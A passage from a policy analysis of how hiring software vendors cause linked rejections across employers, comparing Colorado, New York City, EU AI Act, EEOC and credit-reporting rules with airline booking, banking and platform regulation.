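| The common cause | Only by comparing the answers | Only by comparing the answers | Only by comparing the answers |

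If Ana asks all five employers in any of these places, she may see the same vendor's name and the same "four months" in every reply. But she has no reason to ask all five unless she already suspects a link, and employers answer only for their own decisions. If a recruiter at one of them spent ten minutes on her CV, that employer might not have to explain its decision at all, leaving her with four explanations at most. Each employer can correct its own record, but Colorado's law does not make it tell the other four. The process is also slow. An employer in Colorado has 30 days to send its letter and 45 to finish a review, so even if Ana replied on the day the letter arrived, the result could come 75 days after the rejection, when the job has probably gone.

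European law may let Ana go straight to the vendor instead of asking each employer. If the vendor decides for itself how to use applicants' data, as pymetrics arguably did when it reused old game results, she can ask it for everything it holds about her and for the names of the employers that received it. One reply could then show all five rejections. A vendor that acts only on employers' instructions can refer her back to them.

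Even with full answers, Ana could not compare herself with other applicants or find out how many more employers use the vendor. If the software had misread nothing and scored her low because of how the model weighs her career, she could not tell from five identical scores whether the model was wrong or she was a weak candidate. At pymetrics's average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 1.3% of people who applied to five positions would be rejected for all five even if the decisions were independent. The vendor can count how many actually are, but none of these laws requires it to do so or to disclose the number.

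Part of this problem would be solved if applicants could request their records directly from the vendor, whatever its legal role, much as someone refused credit can get her file from the credit bureau. The vendor could also be required to correct a misread date for every client that received it.

### A register of hiring software

A public register would help people who do not know what to ask. In Policy Options, Shahinfard proposes that Canada create one for "labour algorithms". Any employer that uses software to decide, score or significantly shape hiring, pay, scheduling, discipline or dismissal would file a standard record with a regulator. The record would cover what the system does, what data it uses, which decisions it affects, whether the rules or thresholds have changed, who is responsible for human review, and how workers can challenge a result. The public would see part of the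 record, and the regulator would receive the rest in confidence. Ottawa could start with federal contractors, and the provinces could adopt the model through their own laws.

The proposed record would tell a rejected applicant how to appeal, but it would not name the vendor, so applicants could not see whether several employers used the same one. Adding the vendor, product, version and any underlying language model would take employers very little effort. If records also gave the occupation, region and number of applications, anyone could calculate how much of a local job market one vendor screens, which market reports do not show. If seven of a city's nine hospitals registered the same scoring product, nurses applying to all nine would know that their applications might not be judged independently, and a regulator would know where to inspect first.

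The main risk is that employers would not file. New York's experience suggests that many would decide privately that their software did not count. The regulator could check by requiring each vendor to file its client list, and the vendor could complete most of the record for small employers. Vendors might object that these lists are confidential, though several already advertise their largest customers. Existing registers, such as the Dutch government's, mainly cover public bodies, so there is little evidence of how private employers would behave. The EU's AI Act also provides for a database of high-risk systems.

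A register is useful because it shows researchers, unions and regulators which employers to compare. It cannot show whether the software is fair. It could link to published bias audits, where they exist, but someone would still have to check them. It also would not help Ana find her misread date.

### Unread notices, gaming and secrets

People who apply for 50 jobs will not read 50 notices about automated decisions, and in Colorado they could do little with the information before a rejection. But a notice can be useful even if applicants ignore it. Researchers could measure compliance with New York's law only because it required employers to post audits and notices. Applicants are more likely to read a letter sent after a rejection, since it concerns a decision that has already affected them.

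Crenshaw warns that applicants could use their scores to reverse-engineer a model, and wants employers to disclose only the categories of data behind a score. One score reveals very little, but a coaching company that collected thousands might learn more, so vendors have some reason to worry. But applicants can already adapt to the software without any disclosure, for instance by using ChatGPT to write their CVs. Some of what companies call gaming also helps the companies. If Ana learns that the job requires twelve months' experience and corrects her dates, the employer gets better information.

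The Chamber similarly objects to naming data sources. The October draft required employers to identify each data broker, school or former employer by name, and Crenshaw says this may be impossible for companies with many suppliers. His objection is reasonable for brokers that bought data from other brokers. But it is also reasonable to require employers to name the source that supplied them directly, because an applicant cannot correct a false record if she doesn't know who holds it.

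A trade secret claim can prevent an applicant from getting any explanation. Colorado lets an employer withhold a trade secret from the applicant as long as it tells her it has done so. The employer therefore judges its own claim unless the attorney general investigates. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU's Court of Justice required a company that claims secrecy to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Colorado could adopt the same procedure without making vendors publish anything.

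## Public supervision of hiring systems

When a vendor's software misreads a date and five employers reject the same accountant as a result, only the vendor holds all five records. A public authority could ask for them, but whether it would find the error depends on what it supervises. An authority that supervises products checks whether the software works and whom it rejects. One that supervises employers checks how each company sets its cut-off and whether anyone reads the applications that the software marks down. One that supervises the market compares results across employers and vendors to find people whom many companies reject and occupations that depend on one supplier.

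New York City, Colorado and the EU have each written rules for hiring software, and the EEOC enforces older US discrimination law. None of these regimes supervises the market:

| | Each product | Each employer | The market |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Only through audits that employers commission | Yes, mostly after complaints | No |
| Colorado | Vendors document it, but nobody has to test it | Yes, through notices, explanations and reviews | No |
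| EU's AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes, with extra duties for public bodies | No |
| US federal law | Not directly | Yes, mostly one complaint at a time | No |

### How the EU treats recruitment software

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses outright, including emotion recognition in the workplace, and the Commission's guidelines extend that ban to job interviews. Most of the Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example, and Annex III of the Act lists systems intended to place targeted job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks this year's changes in the text of the law.

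A vendor can claim an exemption if its system only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task, improves work that a person has already finished, or looks for patterns in past decisions. Software that automatically evaluates people from their personal data (profiling) never qualifies, so a résumé scorer is always high-risk. A parser that only copies dates and job titles into fields might qualify, even though its errors can disadvantage one group. Filters that only apply rules written by people probably fall outside the Act.

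Vendors must register exempt systems too. The amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept this duty but shortened the entry. Vendors no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons for claiming the exemption or the countries where they sell the product. Outsiders therefore have less to check, though national authorities can still ask for a vendor's full assessment.

For a high-risk product the vendor has to do the following:

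1. Manage risks, including the risk of discrimination, for as long as the product is on the market.
2. Check that its data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and look for bias. For a product like pymetrics's, this would presumably include the 50 or so employees whom each client picked as examples.
3. Write technical documentation, build in automatic logs, and tell employers about the product's limits and how a person can oversee it.
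4. Assess its own compliance, sign a declaration and register the product in a public EU database.
5. Collect data on how the product performs after sale, and report serious incidents.

No outside body has to confirm the vendor's assessment of a hiring product. This is the weakest part of the EU scheme, similar to New York's reliance on employers to decide whether the law covers them. But EU authorities can demand the evidence behind the vendor's declaration of compliance, and companies that break the high-risk rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

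The amendments also make it easier to test for racial gaps. A vendor or employer may already use sensitive data such as ethnicity if this is strictly necessary to find or correct bias and other data would not be enough. The conditions could hinder independent checks, because the company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias and may not give access to other parties, which might include outside auditors.

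### Who enforces it, and against whom

Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which check individual products rather than study the market as a whole. They can obtain a vendor's documentation and training data and, if other checks are not enough, its source code. Equality bodies that suspect discrimination can get documents through these authorities. The amendments give the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of most systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission also supervises AI embedded in very large online platforms. LinkedIn is one, so the Commission would probably supervise its recruiting tools, while a national authority would still supervise a vendor that uses another company's language model.

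The AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, order access to its systems and fine it daily for refusing. This is a full audit right, unlike the British inspections or the pymetrics study. But none of these authorities has to ask how many people one product rejected at several employers. The EU database would not help much, because it lists products and their makers but not the private companies that use them.

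Employers have fewer duties than vendors, and some apply only to public bodies:

| Duty | Private employer | Public employer |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the software, keep logs for at least six months | Yes | Yes |
| Tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system | Yes | Yes |
| Explain the software's role in an adverse decision on request | Yes | Yes |
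| Register its own use in the EU database | No | Yes |
| Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use | Only if it provides public services | Yes |
| Comply even if the software was on sale before December 2027 and has not changed | No | By 2 August 2030 |

The right to an explanation is broader than the GDPR's rules on automated decisions because it also covers decisions a person made based on the software's output. A recruiter who read a CV for ten minutes and also relied on the score would still have to explain the software's role to the applicant. However, the right only entitles the applicant to learn about one employer's decision.

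### The delay to December 2027

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation moved the date for hiring software to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July, and it came into force on 27 July. (The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated this October, puts the adoption on 29 May, but the Official Journal has the June dates.)

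The delay was mainly due to late technical standards. A vendor that follows an official EU standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Without one, it has to work out for itself what "sufficiently representative" data means and hope the authority agrees. The Commission requested the standards from the European standards bodies in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on vendors' quality management, came out only in October 2026. Several countries had also been slow to set up their authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the vote, presents the postponement as a way to prevent legal uncertainty. The postponement passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

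In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that postponing them does not fix this. Job applicants have the opposite complaint, because the delay makes them wait 16 months longer for protection that legislators had already promised them.

The delay will have a greater effect than it appears to because older products are exempt. The rules will apply to software on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The European Union explains in the preamble that the exemption depends on the date of the first sale of that type and model. A vendor could therefore launch a scoring tool in November 2027 and go on selling the unchanged tool to new private employers for years. Hiring software changes often, so the exemption may not last long in practice. But it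 gives vendors a reason to put off improvements, including a redesign that would reduce bias.

Late standards are a good reason to postpone duties that depend on them, such as testing data for representativeness. But telling applicants that an employer uses the software requires no technical standard, so late standards are a poor reason to postpone that duty. The articles on registration and explanation were not postponed, but they will probably have little effect before December 2027 because they apply to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems start only then.

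### What the EEOC can do, and what it now does

The EEOC can investigate a complaint, subpoena records and sue a private employer, and a commissioner can open a case without a complaint. Under Title VII it can also require employers, unions and employment agencies to keep records and file reports. It has no power to approve or test software before a vendor sells it. Since 1966 it has used its reporting power to make companies with at least 100 employees report their staff numbers each year by job category, race and sex. Olson and Savage (2026) write in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* that these reports helped the agency, which receives over 88,000 complaints a year, set priorities.

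This was the closest thing to market supervision in American employment law, though it counted employees and not applicants. Since 1967 the EEOC has also required some unions to file a smaller report, which counts job applicants and referrals by race and sex. A union that refers workers to many employers stands between workers and jobs, much as a hiring vendor does.

In July the EEOC (2026) proposed ending all six of its regular reports. It argued that collecting racial data from every large employer, without any allegation against them, may violate the Constitution and may push employers to discriminate in order to improve their numbers. It prefers to request data when it investigates a particular complaint. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the commission voted 2–1 on 8 December to end the company reports. Karla Gilbride,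 the agency's general counsel under President Biden, told NPR that investigators would lose a quick way to decide which employers to investigate. Her objection is especially strong for hiring software, because applicants rarely know enough about it to file a complaint.

The EEOC's formal enforcement plan still lists AI in recruiting as a priority. But Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) points out that President Trump's order against disparate-impact enforcement makes it hard to act on software that discriminates unintentionally. The chair, Andrea Lucas, announced in May 2025 that the EEOC would not pursue cases over neutral practices with unequal results. That September the agency told staff to close every pending charge based only on such results, with limited exceptions, and to send the workers letters allowing them to sue within 90 days, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC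 to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). HR Dive reported that a court held that a former Amazon driver lacked standing to challenge the policy.

The EEOC still pursues intentional discrimination, so a vendor that adjusts its models to narrow racial gaps, as pymetrics did, might now attract more scrutiny than one that leaves the gaps alone.

### Federal pressure on state laws

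With the federal agency stepping back, most new American rules on hiring software come from states and cities. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The administration has opposed many state and local laws, however, and that December Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it criticised Colorado's by name. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so blocking these laws would require court rulings or a federal statute that overrides them.

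Employers reasonably complain that the rules vary from place to place. A company hiring in New York, Denver and Los Angeles faces three definitions of covered software and three kinds of notice. But a federal law that removed the state rules without replacing them would leave applicants with only discrimination law, half of which the EEOC declines to enforce. The case for overriding the states is much stronger if the federal law also creates a federal supervisor.

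### A dedicated bureau

In *Establishing a Federal Framework for AI Governance in Employment*, a memo to the US Department of Labor, Mgbahurike and Ocran (2025) propose that Congress create an Automated Employment Bureau inside the department. The bureau would oversee tools used in hiring, promotion, evaluation and dismissal. Vendors would register their tools, and employers could use a tool that materially influences decisions only after the bureau had certified it. Auditors accredited by the bureau would test each tool before use and at regular intervals. They would check for disparate impact, whether the tool predicts what it is supposed to, and how it compares with the process it replaces.

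The public would have access to a register of certified tools with redacted audit summaries. Applicants could complain to the bureau, which could order a vendor to modify a tool or an employer to give back pay. The bureau would fine violators and could use federal contracts to press companies to comply. The plan would take three years, with a law in the first, a pilot in the second (perhaps limited to tools that federal contractors use) and general certification in the third.

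The proposal would fix several faults of New York's law. Employers could choose only accredited auditors, auditors could not decide what to examine, and the results would be in one place. The comparison with the existing process is particularly useful because the pymetrics study did not include one.

Certification before use is harder to apply to hiring software than to a drug or a lift because one vendor can build many models. pymetrics built 555 in about four years. Certifying the platform as a whole would miss the gaps in particular positions, while certifying every model would require about 140 certificates a year for this one vendor, and employers would wait for each. A workable version would be for the bureau to certify the vendor's method once and then sample the models in use.

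A more basic limit is that the memo's audits examine one tool at a time. Linked rejections appear only after several employers have used the software on the same people, so no test before launch can find them. The memo notes that vendors have changed the scale of errors, but it does not list rejections across employers as a subject for audit.

### What watching the market would add

Bommasani and colleagues explain why the usual methods miss linked rejections. A study of one employer does not show what happened to its applicants elsewhere, and an audit of the software alone does not include real applicants' outcomes. Even their own records came from a single vendor, and a supervisor with records from several would be better placed to distinguish a vendor's influence from real differences between applicants.

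Suppose that every hospital in a region rejects 40% of the nurses who apply. The supervisor takes all the nurses whom one hospital rejected and looks at what a second hospital did with them. The figures are invented:

| The second hospital | Share of these nurses it also rejected |
|---|---|
| If its decisions were independent | 40% |
| If it uses a different vendor | 50% |
| If it uses the same vendor | 70% |

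The first ten points could reflect the nurses' real weaknesses, or mistakes that different vendors have in common. The next twenty are associated with sharing a vendor, but the vendor may not have caused them, because hospitals that choose the same product may also want the same kind of nurse. The supervisor could check by following hospitals that switched vendors. If a hospital's rejections came to resemble those of its new vendor's other clients, the software would probably be the reason.

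Vendors already hold almost all the data a public supervisor would need. For each application, this would be an applicant code, the employer, the occupation and region, the date, the model version and the result. Every vendor could use the same secret method to turn email addresses into applicant codes, which would let the supervisor match a person's records across companies. Someone who used two addresses would have two codes, so their records would not all be matched. At about 100 bytes per application, all 4.2 million pymetrics applications would fit in less than half a gigabyte.

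A supervisor could count linked rejections to find people whom every employer turns away, without collecting information about race or sex. This matters in the United States, where the EEOC's constitutional objection is to the routine collection of racial data. The supervisor could request demographic data only when investigating a particular product. The count would also include people outside any protected group.

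The same records would show the supervisor each vendor's share of a local job market, so employers would not have to fill in a register. They would also show how many products run on the same language model and what changes after an update. If a vendor replaces its model and the pass rate for older nurses drops at six hospitals the same week, the supervisor could ask about it before most of the applicants had heard back.

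If employers got hold of a file of everyone's rejections, it would be the blacklist that Ajunwa fears. The law would have to forbid any use of the file in hiring, keep the method for making the codes away from the people who analyse them, and require deletion after a few years. Europe could begin with something more modest. By September 2027, the Commission must publish guidance on how vendors monitor their products after sale, including a voluntary template. The Commission could use the template to ask each vendor how many applicants were rejected by several of its clients, without requiring any personal data. These counts would not allow comparisons between vendors, but they would show where to investigate.

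In the United States, the EEOC can require reports from employers, unions and employment agencies. It might also be able to require them from vendors as employers' agents, the theory Judge Lin accepted in the Workday case, but nobody has tested this theory for reporting, and the present commission is unlikely to try. A new statute would be a safer way to require reports from vendors.

### Costs and risks of supervision

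The EU eases the burden on small vendors by letting small and medium-sized companies use a simplified documentation form and scale their quality systems to their size. Market monitoring could ease it further by having every vendor file a short client list and requiring full records only from those that screened more than, say, a fifth of applications in some occupation and region. A small company that dominates hiring in one trade would then have to send full records, while a larger one with scattered clients might not.

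Supervision can also protect established companies from competition. The EU's exemption for older products does this directly, because a product on sale before December 2027 avoids costs that a newcomer in 2028 must pay. Certification before use would add a waiting period that established vendors could withstand more easily. Inspecting products after launch burdens newcomers less, but lets some bad software reach applicants first. For most hiring tools, inspection after launch seems better, provided that the supervisor can order a vendor to reassess people its software wrongly rejected.

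A regulator may also come to serve the industry or the government of the day. Large vendors can afford to send experts to the committees that write technical standards, and applicants usually cannot. Political control can also change an agency quickly, as it did at the EEOC. According to *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority* in Today's General Counsel, a commissioner whom Trump had removed dropped her lawsuit after the Supreme Court confirmed in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents can dismiss certain officials without cause. Mgbahurike and Ocran take the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as their model, but in the month their memo is dated, the administration told the bureau's staff to stop most of their work. A bureau inside the Labor Department would be even easier to redirect. The best protection is to let others act too, by publishing totals for each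 vendor, giving researchers access and letting applicants sue.

Common standards could make the original problem worse, because if every vendor trains on approved data and has to pass the same accuracy test, their products may reject more of the same people. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate language models agreed more in their errors, so a high accuracy threshold could leave employers choosing among products that make similar errors. The EU's published quality-management standard carries little of this risk because it covers a vendor's procedures, not how its model scores people. Regulators could limit the damage by setting requirements for results and letting vendors choose their methods, but they would need the market records to see whether the products were becoming more alike anyway.

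## Rules borrowed from credit reporting, airline booking, banking and online platforms

Legislators who want to regulate hiring vendors could copy rules from other industries in which many companies rely on a few suppliers. The US credit-reporting law would help individual applicants most. It lets people see a company's file on them, correct it and find out which employers received it, and plaintiffs suing the vendor Eightfold argue that the law already covers hiring software. Airline booking rules deal with biased rankings, banking rules with outages, and the EU's platform laws with risks to the public. All of them would need changes, because none is designed to find people whom many companies reject for the same reason.

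### Credit files and the right to correct them

By the late 1960s, American companies were selling files on people's private lives to lenders, insurers and employers. One company held dossiers on 45 million people, with details of their drinking, marriages and reputations that came largely from their neighbours. The complaint in *Kistler et al v. Eightfold AI Inc* quotes a senator's speech describing the company. Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) in 1970.

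The Act regulates "consumer reporting agencies", companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people in order to sell reports on them. It covers much more than debts. A report on someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics counts if the buyer is expected to use it in deciding whether to hire them. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 1681b* and the sections that follow it, an employer and an agency have to do the following:

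1. The employer gets the applicant's written permission and certifies to the agency that it will follow the rules.
2. The agency uses reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy".
3. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer sends her a copy and a summary of her rights.
4. After rejecting her, the employer tells her which agency supplied the report. She has 60 days to ask the agency for a free copy, and she can dispute anything in it.
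5. If she does, the agency investigates, usually within 30 days, and corrects or deletes whatever is wrong or unverifiable.

The applicant can also ask the agency for her file and for the names of everyone who obtained a report on her for employment purposes in the past two years. These rights would solve most of the problem for Ana, the accountant whom five employers rejected after the same software misread a date. If the vendor were a consumer reporting agency, one request would show her the error and the names of all five employers. Once the vendor had corrected the date, she could require it to notify all five. Colorado's law does neither. The copy in step 3 would also reach her before the decision was final, when she might still get the job. The Act sets no waiting period, but employers commonly allow about five working days.

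These rights have not made credit reports reliable, and disputes fix errors only for people who check their reports. About 40 years after the Act passed, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce it, had 1,001 people check theirs. Roughly one in five found an error that an agency then corrected, and one in twenty had an error that could have meant worse loan terms.

Background checks, which employers use more, are less accurate. *The problem with criminal records* (Lageson and Stewart, 2023) compared official state records for 101 people with two kinds of private check, one regulated by federal law and one not. The regulated checks wrongly attributed at least one entry to 60% of the people, and the unregulated checks did so for 50%. About 90% had at least one real entry missing. Stewart explains in the University of Maryland's *Study Shows Background Checks Don't Always Check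 Out* that companies link records by name, alias and date of birth, which can mix up two people. The two kinds of check may draw on different records, so the study doesn't show that the Act is useless. But somebody needs to test whether companies meet their duty to be accurate.

If the Act applied to hiring software, it would work well for correcting facts but badly for disputing scores. Ana can prove that she spent four years at a firm, but not that her match score of 2 out of 5 should have been 3, because the score is a prediction and the Act doesn't say what makes a prediction accurate. It also sets no test for gaps between groups. Requiring applicants' permission would protect them very little, since anyone who refused would probably lose the chance of the job.

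Software that can score 1,000 people can also send a letter and a copy of the report to everyone it rejects. Employers might object to this, but their main expense would be answering the replies.

### Whether Eightfold is already covered

In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, advised that the Fair Credit Reporting Act could apply to hiring scores. Under *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-06* (2024), this depended on whether the employer used a report to evaluate someone for a job, and whether the company behind the report had assembled or evaluated information about people to produce it. A vendor could meet the second condition by collecting people's data to train a scoring algorithm, or by scoring someone with public data or data from its other clients. The CFPB added that vendors were not necessarily exempt if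 they licensed software to employers instead of selling them reports.

The CFPB (2025) withdrew the circular the following May, along with 66 other guidance documents. NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, from a consumer law centre, notes that the withdrawal notice did not question the reasoning in any of them. However, Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Revokes Guidance in Sweeping Rollback of Agency Policies and Priorities* (2025), a law firm's commentary, criticises the bureau for having tried to overturn 2011 FTC guidance on its own. The circular was never binding, so its withdrawal did not change the law, and the question it addressed is left to the courts.

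Two jobseekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in a California court on 20 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). Eightfold's software scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". The complaint lists Microsoft, Morgan Stanley and Starbucks among the company's more than 100 customers. It alleges that Eightfold supplements applications with social media profiles, location data and records of internet activity, and that applicants never see the result. It also quotes marketing in which Eightfold claims to have profiles of more than a billion people and to analyse data from sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub.

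Eightfold denies the allegations and says its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers". Even so, the Act may still apply. Under the reasoning in the withdrawn circular, a vendor that uses one customer's data to score another customer's applicants could be a consumer reporting agency even if it never looks at social media. The case therefore depends a good deal on whether Eightfold keeps each customer's data separate.

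The case has since moved to the federal court for northern California (Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026). In April Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that employers build the software into their own systems for internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In its July reply brief, the latest reported step, the company said that it sells no reports and compiles no dossiers from outside sources (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026).

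Eightfold's best precedent is *Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae* (2019), decided by the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the court hearing Eightfold's case. Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from lenders, had licensed them software that checked whether a loan met its requirements. The court held that this did not make it a consumer reporting agency. The CFPB thought the case was different because the court had relied partly on Congress's wish to exclude Fannie Mae and partly on the software's purpose, which was to decide what Fannie Mae itself would buy. Eightfold cannot rely on either reason. The case still supports its broader argument that a toolmaker is not responsible for everything its customers evaluate with the tool. Workday makes a similar argument in *Mobley*, but that is a discrimination case, and Kistler and Bhaumik don't have to show that Eightfold's scores were biased or even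 wrong.

The National Law Review puts potential damages at $100 to $1,000 for each willful violation, so a class of 100,000 applicants could claim between $10 million and $100 million. But willfulness may be hard to prove, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that a company does not willfully break the Act by following a reasonable reading of unclear text. With the CFPB's guidance gone, the text is about as unclear as it was before the guidance. A win for the plaintiffs might therefore help future applicants more than past ones.

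TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that the question belongs to legislators. Besides respect for Congress, a good reason for this view is that the Act would cover some vendors and miss others that treat applicants the same way. A vendor that scored each CV from scratch, for one employer at a time and with no outside data, would probably be exempt, even though its software could misread the same date on an applicant's CV at five companies.

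pymetrics would have been a hard case. It collected its game results directly from applicants, and the Act exempts reports that contain only the reporting company's own "transactions or experiences" with a person. The CFPB thought that this exemption did not extend to algorithmic scores. Reusing the results for other clients, as pymetrics did, is also close to what a credit bureau does. A new statute could avoid these distinctions by giving applicants the same rights against any vendor that scores them.

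### The screens travel agents saw

In the early 1980s, many American travel agents looked up flights on terminals supplied by an airline. American Airlines owned the largest system, Sabre, and United owned Apollo. Agents made most of their bookings from the first screen of results, so both airlines wrote ranking rules that put their own flights there.

Suppose a customer wants to leave at 9.00. A rival airline has a flight at 9.05 and the booking system's owner has one at 9.40. If the system ranks flights by how many minutes they are from the requested time but adds 60 to every rival's figure, the rival's flight scores 65 and the owner's scores 40. The owner's less convenient flight is listed first, and neither the agent nor the customer knows why. A small airline, New York Air, reportedly dropped all eight of its daily flights to Detroit after they moved to the bottom of Sabre's screens.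 Robert Crandall, president of American, which owned Sabre, told Congress that preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system.

In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, banned airline-owned reservation systems from using an airline's identity to rank flights. The systems had to apply the same criteria to every airline, disclose them on request and charge all participating airlines on equal terms. Open favouritism largely stopped, but travel agents still tended to book more flights on the airline that had supplied their terminal, which economists called a halo effect. Airlines also learned to exploit the neutral criteria, for example by selling one flight under two partner airlines' codes so that it filled several lines of the screen and pushed competitors off it.

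The Transportation Department, which had inherited the rules, ended them in 2004. By then, US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems and travellers were increasingly booking online. But an independent owner may also have reasons to bias a ranking. In January 2011 Sabre, no longer part of American, pushed the airline's flights down its displays during a contract dispute. American sued, and the companies settled in 2012.

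Europe's code of conduct for booking systems, adopted in 1989 and rewritten in 2009, is more specific than the American rule was. The main display must be neutral, and the 2009 text allows two ways of ordering it. A system can list options by fare, or list non-stop flights by departure time followed by the rest by length of journey. Airlines with a stake in one system may not withhold their flight data from the others. Each system must submit an independently audited report on its ownership and governance every four years.

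Hiring vendors can have similar conflicts of interest. A vendor that also owns a staffing agency could rank the agency's candidates first. A professional network could favour jobseekers who pay for a subscription, and a tracking system with its own scoring product could make competing products awkward to use. Banning vendors from ranking by their own commercial interest, and requiring them to disclose their criteria to employers, would cost them little. An inspector could test compliance with the ban fairly easily by submitting pairs of profiles that differ only in whether the jobseeker has a paid subscription.

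Beyond that, the comparison with airline booking fails. People can agree on when a flight leaves and what it costs, but not on how to rank accountants by merit. An employer usually wants a ranking that reflects its own preferences, so a neutral list of 2,000 applicants by date of application would be no use to it. The 1984 rule, like a ban on giving a model the applicants' race, stops direct favouritism but leaves criteria that can have the same effect indirectly. Airlines at the bottom of the screen could also see where they were listed and had lawyers to complain about it, while rejected applicants usually have neither advantage.

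### Suppliers that many banks share

Banks rent computing, data and software from outside suppliers, and a failure at one supplier can disrupt hundreds of banks at once. Supervisors used to handle this risk through the banks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets them examine the suppliers directly.

Every financial company keeps a register of its technology contracts and marks those that support critical functions. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities then combine the registers and assess how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its customers are, and how easily they could replace it. On 18 November 2025 they designated the first 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Bloomberg. The list also includes SAP, which owns the applicant tracking systems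 SuccessFactors and SmartRecruiters, but the supervisors are interested in what it supplies to financial companies.

One of the three authorities takes the lead for each supplier. It can demand documents and inspect premises. If a supplier refuses, the lead authority can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. A supplier may decline to follow the authority's recommendations if it explains why, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using that supplier.

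In the UK, the Treasury designates "critical third parties" under a 2023 law, and the financial regulators' rules for them took effect in January 2025. A designated supplier must test how it would cope with severe disruption and report serious incidents to the regulators and affected customers. Both regimes are too new for anyone to know whether they prevent failures.

The most useful part of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) for hiring is its register of technology suppliers. The register helps identify which suppliers matter based on who depends on them, so a fairly small company can qualify if its customers have no alternative. A hiring register would have to show this dependence by occupation and region. DORA also keeps banks fully responsible for their own compliance, however much they outsource. A similar rule in hiring would stop employers and vendors from blaming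 each other for a bad rejection.

### An outage and a faulty update

Failures at hiring vendors have already affected many employers at once. In 2018 PageUp, an Australian company that sells recruitment software, found malware in its systems, and several large employers, including Telstra, Coles and Australia Post, suspended their use of the software. In 2025 two security researchers used the password "123456" to get into the system behind McDonald's hiring chatbot, which Paradox supplies, and could have accessed as many as 64 million applicant records.

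If a large vendor's service stops completely, applicants can't submit forms and recruiters can't open them. A five-day outage during a 14-day vacancy removes more than a third of the time available to apply, and applicants who can't try again lose their chance. The simplest remedy is to extend every deadline by the length of the outage. Banking rules also require a plan for leaving a supplier. Reading 2,404 applications, the pymetrics average for an employer, would take 120 hours at three minutes each, so a realistic plan would be to export the applications in a format that another product can read.

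A faulty update can do more harm because nobody notices it. If a vendor handles 60,000 applications a day for 300 employers, each employer receives about 200. Suppose an update stops the vendor's parser from reading one foreign date format, and 1.5% of applicants appear to have no experience. Each employer would wrongly reject three people a day, too few to stand out, but the total across all employers would be 900 a day, or 9,000 in ten working days.

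Banking-style rules could limit the damage in three ways:

1. Before releasing an update, the vendor runs the old and new versions on the same applications. With 3,000 applications, about 45 would change from pass to fail because of missing dates, and a person who read a few of them would see the cause.
2. The vendor releases the update to a small group of employers first and keeps the old version ready.
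3. If a fault gets through anyway, the vendor reports it to the regulator and every affected employer within days.

Financial rules don't cover what should happen next. The vendor should score the 9,000 people again, and employers with open vacancies should reconsider those who now pass. Some of the jobs will already be filled, and an employer can't easily dismiss the person it hired, whereas a bank can usually reverse a wrong payment. Testing before release is therefore more important in hiring than the modest cost of an outage would suggest.

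The larger difference is that financial supervisors worry mainly about services stopping. A model that rejects the same people at 50 companies could meet every reliability standard, and a supervisor who checked only reliability would help keep it running.

### The EU's rules for large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is aimed at harm that a service causes in normal use. It applies to online intermediaries of all sizes, but its strictest duties are for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including LinkedIn. Each year LinkedIn must assess the risks its service creates for society, including risks to fundamental rights, and take steps to reduce them. Independent auditors check its compliance. It may not use sensitive data such as ethnicity to personalise advertisements, and it must explain the main factors in its recommendations and offer a version that doesn't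 rely on profiling.

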